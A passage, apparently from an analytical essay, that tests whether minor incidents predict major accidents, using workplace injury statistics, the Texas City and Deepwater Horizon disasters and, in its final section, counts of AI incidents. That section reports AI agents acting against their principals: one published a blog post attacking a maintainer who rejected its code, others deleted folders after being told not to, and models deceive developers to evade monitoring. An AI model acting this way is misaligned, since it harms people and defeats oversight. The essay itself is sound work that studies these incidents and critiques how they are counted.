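| 2023 | 2,369 | 200 | 5,283 | 3.5 |
| 2024 | 2,340 | 148 | 5,070 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | 2,305 | 109 | – | – |

Over this decade, injuries hardly changed until 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when they fell by a fifth. They have since regained about a third of that drop. Between 2022 and 2024, deaths fell by 8% while injuries stayed level, the reverse of the pattern that critics of the pyramid usually describe. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises caution in comparing deaths since 2023 with earlier years because it changed its classifications. Still, the death rate has improved little in a decade, and violence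 doesn't explain why. Excluding homicides and suicides, the rate was 2.9 per 100,000 workers in both 2013 and 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Work-related Fatality Trends*.

In 2025, American employers recorded 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, and the total number was the lowest since the current series began in 2003. About half of the decline from the previous year came from respiratory illnesses, which had surged during the pandemic. A firm's recorded rate therefore falls when its staff catch fewer infections, even if its scaffolding is as dangerous as before.

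Comparing industries by their recordable injury rates is just as misleading, because it makes construction look safer than health care. In 2024, construction had 2.2 recordable cases per 100 workers, slightly fewer than private industry as a whole and far fewer than health care, which had 3.4. Yet Construction Dive reported that 1,034 construction workers died that year, about a fifth of all deaths at work. Construction had only 7% of private industry's recordable cases.

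### What else could explain the gap

Changes in reporting may explain why recorded injuries fell while deaths persisted, because an employer can leave a cut hand out of the records far more easily than a death. Cooper's *Take with a large pinch of salt* cites British estimates that workers do not report 57 to 80% of incidents and that employers fail to report about half of recordable incidents to the regulator. In a 2015 British study, a quarter of the injuries that employers had classed as less serious were major. In the United States, BCSP's *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* cites an evaluation that put the possible error rate in injury reporting at up to 66%.

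Under-reporting creates a downward trend only if it gets worse. If injuries really fell by 30% between 1992 and 2019, as deaths did, the share that employers recorded would have had to drop by 55%, for instance from 80% to 36%, to produce a recorded fall of 68.5%. Employers who can win contracts or bonuses with a low injury rate have a reason to record fewer injuries. But the British and American estimates of under-reporting cover only particular times, so they can't show whether recording became that much worse.

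A change in the mix of industries could also widen the gap. If workers moved from average private-sector jobs into construction, the national injury rate would fall slightly and deaths would rise, even if no workplace had become safer or more dangerous. A move from factories to offices would probably lower both rates. An analyst would have to compare injuries and deaths within each industry over time to remove this effect.

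Better medical care has the opposite effect. If surgeons now save a worker who would have died after the same fall in 1992, deaths decrease but injuries do not. Medical progress therefore can't explain why deaths fell more slowly than injuries, and without it the gap might be even wider. Treatment can also affect the injury count, because employers must record an injury that needs medical treatment but not one that needs only first aid. Cooper notes that some employers exploit the unclear boundary.

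### Comparing accidents of the same kind

The two Finnish studies described earlier don't explain the gap. Saloniemi and Oksanen had no data on causes, and Salminen and colleagues compared fatal accidents only with other serious ones, not with cuts and sprains.

A database that sorts accidents by the harm they did will group a foot broken by stepping on a stone with one broken under a forklift truck. Jörgensen (2015) asked more generally whether the many accidents recorded in the database of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, could help prevent serious ones.

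Sorting accidents by hazard is more promising. *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 study by Linda Bellamy as evidence that the type of hazard distinguishes severe accidents from mild ones. Bellamy grouped Dutch accidents by hazard and concluded that the less serious ones can help prevent the worst if they involve the same hazard. This supports Hale's proposal of separate pyramids.

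*Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety* (Marshall, Hirmas and Singer, 2018) proposes a statistical test of the ratio claim. One part of the model estimates how often accidents happen, and another estimates what proportions are minor, serious and fatal. The pyramid holds if these proportions stay the same when the accident rate falls.

Most firms have no deaths in a given year, so their records alone would put the fatal share at zero. The model avoids this by starting from an expected set of proportions and updating it with the firm's own accidents. For the fatal share, the calculation has this form:

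estimated fatal share = (expected deaths + observed deaths) ÷ (expected accidents + observed accidents)

Suppose the starting expectation is weighted as if it came from 1,000 accidents, 2 of them fatal. If a firm then has 200 accidents and no deaths, the estimated share of its accidents that are fatal is 2 in 1,200, or 1 in 600.

Marshall and colleagues applied the test to more than 50,000 Chilean workplaces over 28 months and rejected the pyramid across industries and regions. In such a large sample, even small differences in proportions are statistically significant, so a manager can't judge from the rejection alone how misleading the pyramid would be. A single firm, by contrast, has so few serious accidents that the test would seldom reject the pyramid even if it were false. A firm that passed could also resemble the roofing firm described earlier, where cuts and falls rose together but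 had different causes.

### Why a company's injury rate is mostly noise

Companies usually judge their safety by the recordable injury rate:

recordable injury rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

Two hundred thousand hours is about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Clients use the rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to evaluate managers, often treating a drop from 1.6 to 1.2 as an improvement.

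Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, argue that such differences are mostly due to chance. They model injury counts with a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events that occur independently. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. The company would need about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work by 150,000 people, to establish that its true rate lies between 0.95 and 1.05.

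In one of their examples, a company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, and a larger one with 24 injuries in 6 million hours has a rate of 0.8. The larger company's range (0.54 to 1.19) overlaps the smaller one's (0.69 to 2.95) but doesn't fit entirely within it, although they say it does. Overlapping ranges also don't prove that two rates are the same. But the rates don't clearly differ in a direct comparison either, because chance would produce a difference this large about one time in five if both companies were equally safe.

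Hallowell and colleagues also analysed monthly records from ten construction organisations over 15 years. They concluded that 96 to 98% of the variation in the injury rate was random and that a company would need at least 100 months of data to predict its future rate reasonably well. They found no association between the injury rate and deaths.

The paper reports that these records cover 3.26 trillion hours of work, which can't be right. Over 15 years, that would be 217 billion hours a year for ten organisations, more than the roughly 210 billion that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2025 imply for all of American private industry. The correct figure may be 3.26 billion, equivalent to about 109,000 full-time workers across the ten organisations. Hallowell and colleagues (2021) repeated the larger number in the journal version. The mistake doesn't affect the confidence intervals,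 which follow from the Poisson distribution, but it makes the evidence on deaths look much stronger than it is.

Safety work can still lower an injury rate that is "random" in this sense. A company with 5 million hours a year and a true rate of 1.0 can expect 25 injuries a year, or about two a month, and chance alone will often produce none or four. By the formula used earlier for major accidents, the company would need about two years of records from both before and after a change to detect a halving of its injuries, and 14 years on each side to detect a 20% reduction. An annual bonus for a small improvement therefore mostly rewards luck, as Hallowell and colleagues say. Their claim that the rate is "virtually meaningless" for almost all companies goes too far, because companies of this size can use it to detect large changes.

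The result on deaths is weaker still. If the ten organisations worked 3.26 billion hours and had deaths at the 2024 national rate, they would have had about 54 deaths across 1,800 monthly records. The paper gives neither the actual number of deaths nor a confidence interval for the association. Random monthly variation in the injury rate would also hide most of any link with deaths. Hallowell and colleagues conclude that injuries and deaths "occur for different reasons", but they had only counts and hours, so Wright's objection to inferring causes from such data applies to them too.

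ENR, a construction magazine, reported that the paper excited safety professionals, one of whom called it "tremendously validating". Cooper is more cautious and concludes that the question remains open. He considers the American mining research strong evidence for prediction, but he also cites an Australian mining study in which deaths persisted while lost-time injuries declined, and an oil industry committee's 2005 conclusion that injury rates had little value for predicting deaths.

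The results from construction and mining are easier to reconcile than Cooper suggests, because the mining researchers had data on tens of thousands of sites and hundreds of deaths, enough to detect weak relationships that data from ten organisations would not reveal. Even in the mining data, lost-time injuries had almost no predictive value once the researchers adjusted for hours worked. An injury rate can be weakly related to deaths across many sites and still be useless for judging which of two contractors is more likely to have a fatal accident.

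### Sorting injuries by what they could have caused

Many companies now try to identify the injuries and near misses that could have been much worse. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* (Martin and Black, 2015) studied seven multinational firms with about a million workers and contractors, in industries including mining, shipping, chemicals and food service. The researchers read 1,028 accounts of events, mostly from 2008 and 2009, and judged whether each event, if repeated, could realistically kill someone or cause a life-threatening or life-altering injury.

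They found that 21% of reported cases had this potential. Among less serious injuries, the share ranged from 10% at one firm to 36% at another. The category includes potential for serious injuries that would not kill, although people sometimes describe the result as a fifth of injuries having *fatal* potential. The study excluded ergonomic injuries, such as strained backs. If these made up a third of the firms' injuries, roughly the share of overexertion in the national figures given earlier, and none could have been serious, the share among all injuries would be about 14%. Martin and Black also excluded explosions and other disasters with several deaths, so their results apply mainly to accidents that kill one person.

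The yes-or-no judgement is a simple way to rate severity potential, and it keeps hundreds of minor cuts from outweighing a few dropped loads. But unlike the nuclear regulator's probabilities, it gives every event above the threshold the same weight.

Martin and Black also argue that high-potential and low-potential events have different causes. They compared 55 high-potential cases with 35 others:

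| Main cause | High potential | Low potential |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of a life-saving rule or programme | 42% | 0% |
| Unrecognised change during a routine task | 29% | 17% |
| Other human factors | 11% | 74% |

Part of this contrast follows from how they sorted the cases. Life-saving rules cover work that can kill, such as work at height or in confined spaces. Someone who cuts a finger while opening a box has not broken a rule about safety harnesses, so breaking such a rule can hardly cause a low-potential injury. The comparison is useful for deciding where to direct safety work but is weak evidence against shared underlying causes, such as poor supervision or too few staff.

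A statistical model correctly classified 78% of 457 cases as high or low potential, using details such as whether people were working under suspended loads. But 319 of the cases were high potential, so labelling every case that way would have been right 70% of the time. The labels were also the researchers' judgements of what could have happened, so the model's accuracy is not evidence that firms with more high-potential events later had more deaths.

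Martin and Black recommend adding a column to the official injury log to mark high-potential cases. Cooper suggests tracking the rate of actual and potential serious injuries. Either measure would direct attention to the right events, but would depend on a judgement that managers could change. Martin and Black's raters agreed more than 90% of the time, but they did not stand to earn a bonus by marking fewer cases.

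### Measuring dangerous energy

Later methods rely less on judgement because they start from physical energy, which observers can estimate before anyone gets hurt. Bayona and colleagues treat a hazard as high-energy if it exceeds 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of a 50-kilogram load that has fallen three metres. Their examples include falls from more than four feet (1.2 m) and vehicles moving near people on foot.

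In a high-energy control assessment, a trained observer watches a crew at work and calculates the share of high-energy hazards that have a direct control. A direct control acts on the source of the energy and still works if somebody makes an unrelated mistake. Examples are installing a solid barrier, using fall-arrest equipment, and disconnecting and locking a machine. A crew that faces three high-energy hazards and has a direct control for one scores 33%. The observer could notice that someone had removed the fence under the hypothetical factory's crane, but the removal would not affect the injury count until a load hit somebody.

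Some of the same researchers have also proposed an injury rate weighted by severity, in which one lost-time injury counts as much as 15 first-aid cases. As Bayona and colleagues calculate it, the formula has no term for deaths. It also counts only actual injuries, so a heavy load that misses a worker by a few centimetres does not raise the rate.

### Does the alternative predict serious injuries?

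Until recently, researchers had not shown that a good control score goes with fewer deaths or serious injuries. Research by Bayona and others in 2025 examined how energy-based training affected safety briefings and hazard control. Better briefings and controls can help prevent injuries, but they are not proof that injuries fell. The 2026 study compared control scores with injury records at 31 utilities and construction firms in the United States and Canada.

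Observers carried out 560 control assessments over three months in 2024. The researchers collected injury records for the 18 months before the assessments and the four months after, covering 361 million hours of work. On average, the firms had direct controls for 54% of the high-energy hazards. Each additional percentage point was associated with about 3% fewer serious injuries and deaths in the following four months. By this estimate, a firm with direct controls for 60% of the hazards would have about a quarter fewer serious injuries and deaths than one with controls for 50%.

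The evidence is still thin. The firms had 106 deaths and serious injuries in the full 22 months, so probably only about 20 occurred in the four months after the assessments. The firms had volunteered, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. The scores are also imprecise, because each firm had only about 20 assessments. If the results vary as much as the researchers expected, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points.

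Some of the results were the opposite of those expected. Serious injuries were later more common at firms with better safety briefings before work, and firms with better controls had more injuries that led to lighter duties or a job transfer. Bayona and colleagues suggest that firms with formal briefings may report serious injuries more consistently. If reporting differs that much between firms, it could also have affected the association between controls and serious injuries.

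The study also gives some support to the recordable injury rate. A firm's control score was nearly 4 points lower for each additional recordable injury per 100 workers in the previous 18 months, after adjusting for whether the firm was a utility or a contractor. Firms with better controls also had fewer first-aid cases and lost-time injuries afterwards. These findings are hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion by Hallowell, a co-author of both papers, that the rate is meaningless for almost all companies. They suggest that some firms manage both minor and deadly hazards better than others, as the predictive claim requires.

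Researchers would need far more data to show that control assessments prevent deaths. The 31 firms had only four deaths in 22 months. At that rate, reliably detecting whether the method had halved deaths would take more than 20 years of records from before the firms adopted it and as many from afterwards. Counting all serious injuries would shorten each period to about ten months. But researchers would then have to assume that fewer serious injuries mean fewer deaths, a narrower version of the assumption Heinrich's followers made about minor injuries.

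## Texas City and Deepwater Horizon: good injury records before disasters

Oil refineries record injuries the same way as factories and building firms, but their worst accidents are explosions that can kill many people at once. In 2004, BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had the lowest recordable injury rate in its history, about a third of the average for American refineries. On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

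The accident happened while operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Fifteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 48 metres deep, but the control room display showed 2.4 metres. A separate high-level alarm failed. Liquid then spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight forced open relief valves further down.

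The valves emptied into a drum with a stack that was open to the air. The drum overflowed, and liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the cloud. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 37 metres from the drum.

### What managers concluded from the injury rate

BP's executives knew that Texas City had problems. Three workers had died there in 2004, and a burst pipe had caused a $30 million fire. In August 2004, the refinery's process safety manager reported that the site accounted for more than 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, while personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and cuts. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said that executives had considered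 intervening further but had not, because the injury rate had improved.

The Texas City refinery's safety plan of 15 March 2005 included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance that year "may be the best ever", and thanked them for work that had raised everyone's bonuses.

The three deaths had little effect on the injury rate. The official American rate leaves deaths out. BP included them but counted each as one injury, so a death raised the rate no more than a cut that needed stitches. The rate may also have been too low by an unknown amount, since, according to the safety plan, staff were not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences".

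On the Board's recommendation, BP appointed an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence of acceptable process safety. It argued that explosions are too rare to affect injury figures in an ordinary year, so these figures reflect only how well a company controls the hazards behind routine injuries. It added that companies tend to manage what they measure, so a focus on injuries can make them complacent about explosions.

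The Baker Panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale. A manager therefore can't predict from such weaknesses which refinery will explode, or when. The panel also acknowledged that it had no comparable information about other companies and could not say whether BP was better or worse.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that oversees workplace safety, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. The Chemical Safety Board found that this had reduced the agency's attention to rare but catastrophic accidents.

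### Eight earlier releases from the same stack

Between 1994 and 2004, the stack that released the fatal cloud had eight serious incidents. It caught fire twice, and flammable vapour from the stack or its drains formed a cloud at or near ground level six times. On 12 February 1994, for example, another tower in the same unit filled with liquid, relief valves opened into the drum, and a cloud formed. The cloud did not ignite, and firefighters sprayed water until it dispersed. The events were otherwise almost the same as in 2005.

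These releases were precursors that needed only a spark and people nearby to become a disaster. They were also evidence of a specific fault that BP could have fixed by connecting the stack to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. After a release in March 2004 in which 4,015 pounds (1,821 kg) of hexane alone escaped, BP calculated that a flare would have cut total emissions to less than 150 pounds (68 kg). BP's engineers had proposed a flare two years earlier, but the company chose a cheaper option.

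The six clouds that did not ignite were weak evidence that the stack was safe. If each cloud had a 20% chance of igniting, the probability of six in a row failing to ignite would be:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Even if each cloud had a 39% chance of igniting, all six would fail to ignite about one time in 20. These figures are rough because the clouds differed in size and location, but they show that a short run without ignition offers little reassurance. Placing occupied trailers beside the unit also made every later release potentially more severe.

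The liquid level in the tower rose above the range of the gauge in 15 of the 19 start-ups before the accident, and in eight of them it stayed there for over an hour. It never rose as high as in March 2005, but the Chemical Safety Board considers these start-ups near misses that the company should have investigated. Operators had instead learned that they could run the tower this way without consequences.

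No manager at the time had a list of the eight releases. The Board had to compile one from interviews, logbooks, environmental reports and fire department records, because three of the eight were not in any company database. On 27 February 1994, relief valves opened five or six times over four hours, but the event log contained an entry for only a single discharge of two or three minutes.

Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP, investigated two of the releases in 1994. The Board's summary states that neither company investigated any of the eight, but its detailed history describes this investigation. Two of the resulting recommendations called for a review of the drum and stack, but nobody signed them off as completed, and the equipment stayed as it was. When Amoco replaced the drum and stack in 1997, it installed similar equipment, again without a flare.

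The releases were therefore a much better warning than the injury rate. Nobody could have predicted an overfilled tower from the number of cuts and falls, and preventing all of those injuries would have left the stack open to the air. The two kinds of accident may still have shared underlying causes. In a survey of the refinery shortly before the explosion, workers blamed accidents on production pressure and understaffing, which could lead to a fall as well as a fire. But managers had focused on the injuries, and the injury rate improved while the equipment deteriorated.

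### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, five years after the Texas City explosion, oil and gas escaped from a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from the contractor Transocean. The explosion killed eleven workers. Managers from both companies were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

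The praise was for avoiding accidents such as falls and crushed fingers. The risk of a blowout depended on other things, above all the cement at the bottom of the well, which was supposed to keep oil and gas out. Hours before the explosion, the crew tested this seal by lowering the pressure in the well. The pressure built up again when it should have stayed at zero, which meant the seal was leaking. But the crew and BP's supervisors accepted another explanation and treated the test as a success. They then replaced heavy drilling fluid with seawater, removing much of the weight that had been holding back the oil and gas.

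One failed test was better evidence of a blowout than seven years of injury records, because it measured the barrier that had to hold.

### A test across 1,086 plants

Texas City and Deepwater Horizon prove that a disaster can follow a good injury record. Like the disasters Hale names, they can't show how often a good record is misleading, because that requires a comparison with plants that never had a major accident.

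*Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) compared injury rates at plants that had reported serious chemical accidents with those at plants that had not. The study combined two federal databases, one of work injuries and illnesses and one of accidental chemical releases. It matched records for 1,086 American plants from 1996 to 2000, including oil refineries, chemical factories, refrigerated warehouses and poultry processors. One of the researchers, Isadore Rosenthal, also served on the Baker Panel.

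| Consequence of the chemical accident | Plants with such an accident | Their average injury rate | Average rate at other plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 95 | 3.36 | 3.42 |
| Death, major property damage, evacuation, sheltering indoors or environmental damage | 53 | 2.62 | 3.46 |

The rates are injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. Plants in the second row had an average rate 24% lower than plants without such accidents. Sending all the inspectors to the plants with the most injuries would have tended to miss the plants in the second row.

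This doesn't mean that injuries protect a plant from explosions. Poultry processors have many injuries but few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and far more that can explode. Elliott and colleagues therefore gave each plant a hazard score:

hazard score = sum, over all listed chemicals, of log₂(largest amount stored ÷ reporting threshold)

The threshold is lower for more dangerous chemicals. A chemical stored at twice its threshold adds 1 to the score, and one stored at eight times its threshold adds 3. Plants with higher scores tended to have lower injury rates (a correlation of −0.44), so a comparison that doesn't adjust for the score mixes the effects of safety management with those of industry type.

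After adjustment for the hazard score, injury rates had no statistically significant relationship with accidents that injured someone (p = 0.14) or with those that had the other consequences (p = 0.091). Separate analyses of 335 food processors and 228 chemical manufacturers also found no significant relationship between injury rates and injury-causing accidents. Plants with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year seemed to have a higher risk of these accidents, but this could be due to chance.

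Elliott and colleagues concluded there was "only weak evidence" that good everyday safety prevents major accidents. Their result is a good reason not to treat a low injury rate as proof that a plant is safe from explosions. It is weaker evidence that injury rates and major accidents are unrelated, because the sample included far fewer serious accidents than the mining studies. The researchers also compared injuries and releases over the same five years, so they did not test whether injuries in one year predicted a chemical accident in the next.

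### A separate pyramid for process accidents

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, and the United Steelworkers union develop indicators for process safety. The API published its standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. It arranges the indicators in a pyramid with four tiers:

| Tier | What companies track | Example |
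|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes of material with the most serious consequences, or above a set amount | the Texas City explosion |
| 2 | Escapes with lesser consequences, or above a lower limit | a smaller leak of flammable liquid |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | a tower filled beyond its safe limit |
| 4 | How well the site carries out its safety work | overdue equipment inspections |

The first two tiers are intended for public reporting, and the other two mainly for a site's own use. Unlike Heinrich's pyramid, this one leaves out falls and cuts unrelated to a release. It comes close to Hale's proposal of a separate pyramid for each type of accident, although it still groups events as different as a leaking pump and an overfilled tower. A count within a tier also gives every event the same weight, unlike the nuclear regulator's probabilities.

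A Tier 3 count of exceeded limits covers only dangers that a company has already recognised. At Texas City, it would have missed all 15 start-ups in which the liquid rose above the gauge, because BP had not set a safe upper limit for the level in the tower.

BP already tracked some measures that would fit the lower tiers. The figures below come from the Baker Panel and the Chemical Safety Board. A loss of containment is any escape of material from the equipment meant to hold it.

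| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| Process safety tasks completed | 95% | not given | 79% |

Losses of containment at Texas City rose by 52% in the two years before the explosion, while the injury rate fell to its record low. A useful indicator would rise before a disaster, as losses of containment did here, but this is only one refinery. Texas City was also the third-largest refinery in the country, so it had more equipment that could leak. BP's much smaller refinery in Toledo had 99 losses of containment in 2005, more than five times as many as the refinery in Carson, but it had no comparable disaster.

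The other measures are harder to interpret. Overdue inspections at Texas City fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004, so a manager relying on the longer trend would have thought the refinery was becoming safer. At the Cherry Point refinery, BP's records showed almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found several overdue vessels and numerous overdue pipe inspections. The completion of safety tasks at Texas City fell after BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Restoring the bonus might have raised the figure, but staff there already habitually ticked off safety checks they had not done.

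BP's five refineries are too few to show whether the pyramid's lower tiers predict its upper ones. Researchers would need to compare lower-tier events at many plants with major releases in later years, adjusting for the amount and type of hazardous work. Tiers 3 and 4 make this difficult because each site can choose measures that suit its own equipment, so two refineries with the same number of Tier 3 events may have counted different things.

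## Counts of AI incidents: what a rising or falling total can show

AI developers have no shared indicators like the oil industry's four tiers, so researchers and officials count the incidents that appear in the press, a public database or social media. These totals have mostly grown. Some people take the growth as a sign that a disaster is becoming more likely, applying to AI the claim that minor incidents predict major accidents.

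### How the pyramid entered AI policy

The clearest borrowing comes from Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference. They reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries to see what regulators of AI could learn. One of their suggestions is that people should be able to report near misses as well as harm, and they support it with three statements about other fields:

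- In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none.
- By another estimate, near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.
- Reducing the number of near misses can also reduce the number of harmful events.

Wei and Heim suggest that people could learn about safety from AI near misses too, if the mix of harmless and harmful incidents in AI is similar to that in hospitals or other fields. They do not infer that one AI disaster follows every 300 near misses, or that a growing number of near misses predicts a disaster.

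The condition is unclear, however, because the two medical figures disagree and AI can't resemble both. The hospital study implies about four harmless incidents for each harmful one, while the other estimate, which probably goes back to Heinrich, allows up to 300. The condition is also unnecessary, because Kaplan's team learned how to fix a strip of blood labels from one report, regardless of the ratio of near misses to injuries. Wei and Heim cite a single paper from 1999 for the third statement, the intervention claim, and the later evidence from mines and factories doesn't establish it.

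Wei and Heim are more cautious about copying aviation's confidential reporting system. American railways tried a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies, which compete fiercely and guard technical details, would be more willing to take part.

Other proposals rely on precursors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 1 applies when warning signs have appeared only in research, and level 2 when isolated incidents occur in real use or several research findings point to the same sign. These levels do not require a count of incidents, but they are still affected by how much AI is used. If a behaviour occurs once in 10 million sessions, a laboratory that runs 10,000 sessions will almost certainly miss it, while 100 million sessions of ordinary use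 will produce about ten cases. The warning level could therefore rise because more people use AI, even if no model has become more dangerous.

### What the databases count

Stanford University's AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That is a 2.4-fold rise in two years, so if AI use grew by more than that, incidents per use fell. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), which reports these counts, interprets the increase as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. That may be true, but we can't tell from the totals without a measure of use.

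| Collection | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | documented incidents | 2023 | 149 |
| | | 2024 | 233 |
| | | 2025 | 362 |
| AI Incident Database | new entries | August–October 2025 | 101 |
| | | May–July 2026 | 148 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | incidents in posts on X | 12 October–12 November 2025 | 65 |
| | | 9 February–12 March 2026 | 319 |
| | | June 2026 | 158 |
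| | | July 2026 | 306 |

The public AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports. Its totals in the table come from two editions of its *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2025) and Atherton (2026). They count new entries, and editors process some cases long after the event, so a quarter's total can rise without any increase in incidents. The database also has a leaderboard that ranks contributors to encourage more submissions, a practice Wright warned railway companies against.

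The entries also have very different causes, including deepfake scams, data leaks, disinformation and chatbots that may have harmed young people. Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database concerns a California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. That is a serious abuse of a surveillance tool, but a hundred more cases like it would be no evidence of whether an AI system might escape its operators' control.

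Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that there is no common definition of an AI incident. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines by harm that has occurred, such as a death or a serious disruption of infrastructure. California's law SB 53 also covers some events that cause no harm. For example, a developer must report when a model deceives it to evade monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The same event could therefore appear in California's records but not in the EU's.

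A catalogue with strict criteria contains far fewer incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, acted clearly against the user's intention. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded about seven times as many incidents in 32 days.

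News coverage of one incident count can add to another. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from the news. When newspapers covered the observatory's total for July 2026, the monitor added the story as a new entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

### How the Loss of Control Observatory works

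The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs the observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The observatory looks for scheming, which Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI's developers or users intend. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, such as disobeying an instruction openly. The first count took four steps:

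1. The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026.
2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts at least 5.
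4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and arrived at 698 incidents.

Of these incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. The scores form a pyramid, and its top two layers happen to match Heinrich's ratio of 1 to 29. But the scale mainly measures how convincing the evidence of scheming is and, to a lesser extent, how serious and strategic the behaviour was. The observatory scores the resulting harm separately.

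In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a software library with about 130 million downloads a month. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. This hurt one person's reputation, but the agent had taken several steps to pressure him without being instructed to. An agent that wiped a company's database because it misread a command would do more damage but probably score lower, since the scoring rules require the model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors.

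Almost three quarters of the incidents scored 5, the minimum to be counted, so the total depends heavily on where the threshold is set. If the scoring model had marked every post one point lower, there would have been 182 incidents. When the researchers checked 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the incidents involved the scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, so it was partly grading its own behaviour.

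Fifty-two posts are also too few to detect a low rate of false alarms, and even a low rate matters here because genuine cases are so rare. If the model wrongly gave 5 or more to just 0.2% of the irrelevant posts, those errors would make up about 365 of the 895 high scores. Ruling out an error rate that high would require checking about 1,500 irrelevant posts and finding no errors. Fake screenshots could add more false cases, although the researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and implausible claims.

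### What could explain a fivefold rise

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Chance can't explain a change that large. A change of scorer can't explain it either, because one model graded the whole period. False alarms are an unlikely explanation, because they should grow roughly in line with the number of posts the model scores, which rose only 1.7-fold.

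Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that people talking more about AI doesn't fully explain the rise. Posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose even less, 1.3-fold, while the share of screened posts that counted as incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. They conclude that AI may be misbehaving more often, but they also mention wider use of agents and changes in reporting as possible explanations.

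The comparison is weakened because it accounts for general interest in AI but not for a shift from chatbots to agents. Users can document an agent's misbehavior more easily than a chatbot's annoying answer, for example by posting a screenshot of a log that shows the agent deleting a folder after being told not to. During those five months, developers released several new models for agents, as well as OpenClaw, a free program for running them. If people moved from chatbots to agents, the share of posts with good evidence would rise even if agents behaved exactly as before.

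The recorded number is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = agent sessions × incidents per session × share of incidents that someone notices and posts

Only the left-hand side is known. If the number of sessions tripled and users became 50% more likely to post, those two changes would multiply the total by 4.5, so incidents per session would have risen by only 9%. If sessions quadrupled instead, incidents per session would have fallen by 18%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they would need the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't, and that their method can't provide it. In the mines, the same adjustment for exposure removed most of the apparent link between injuries and deaths.

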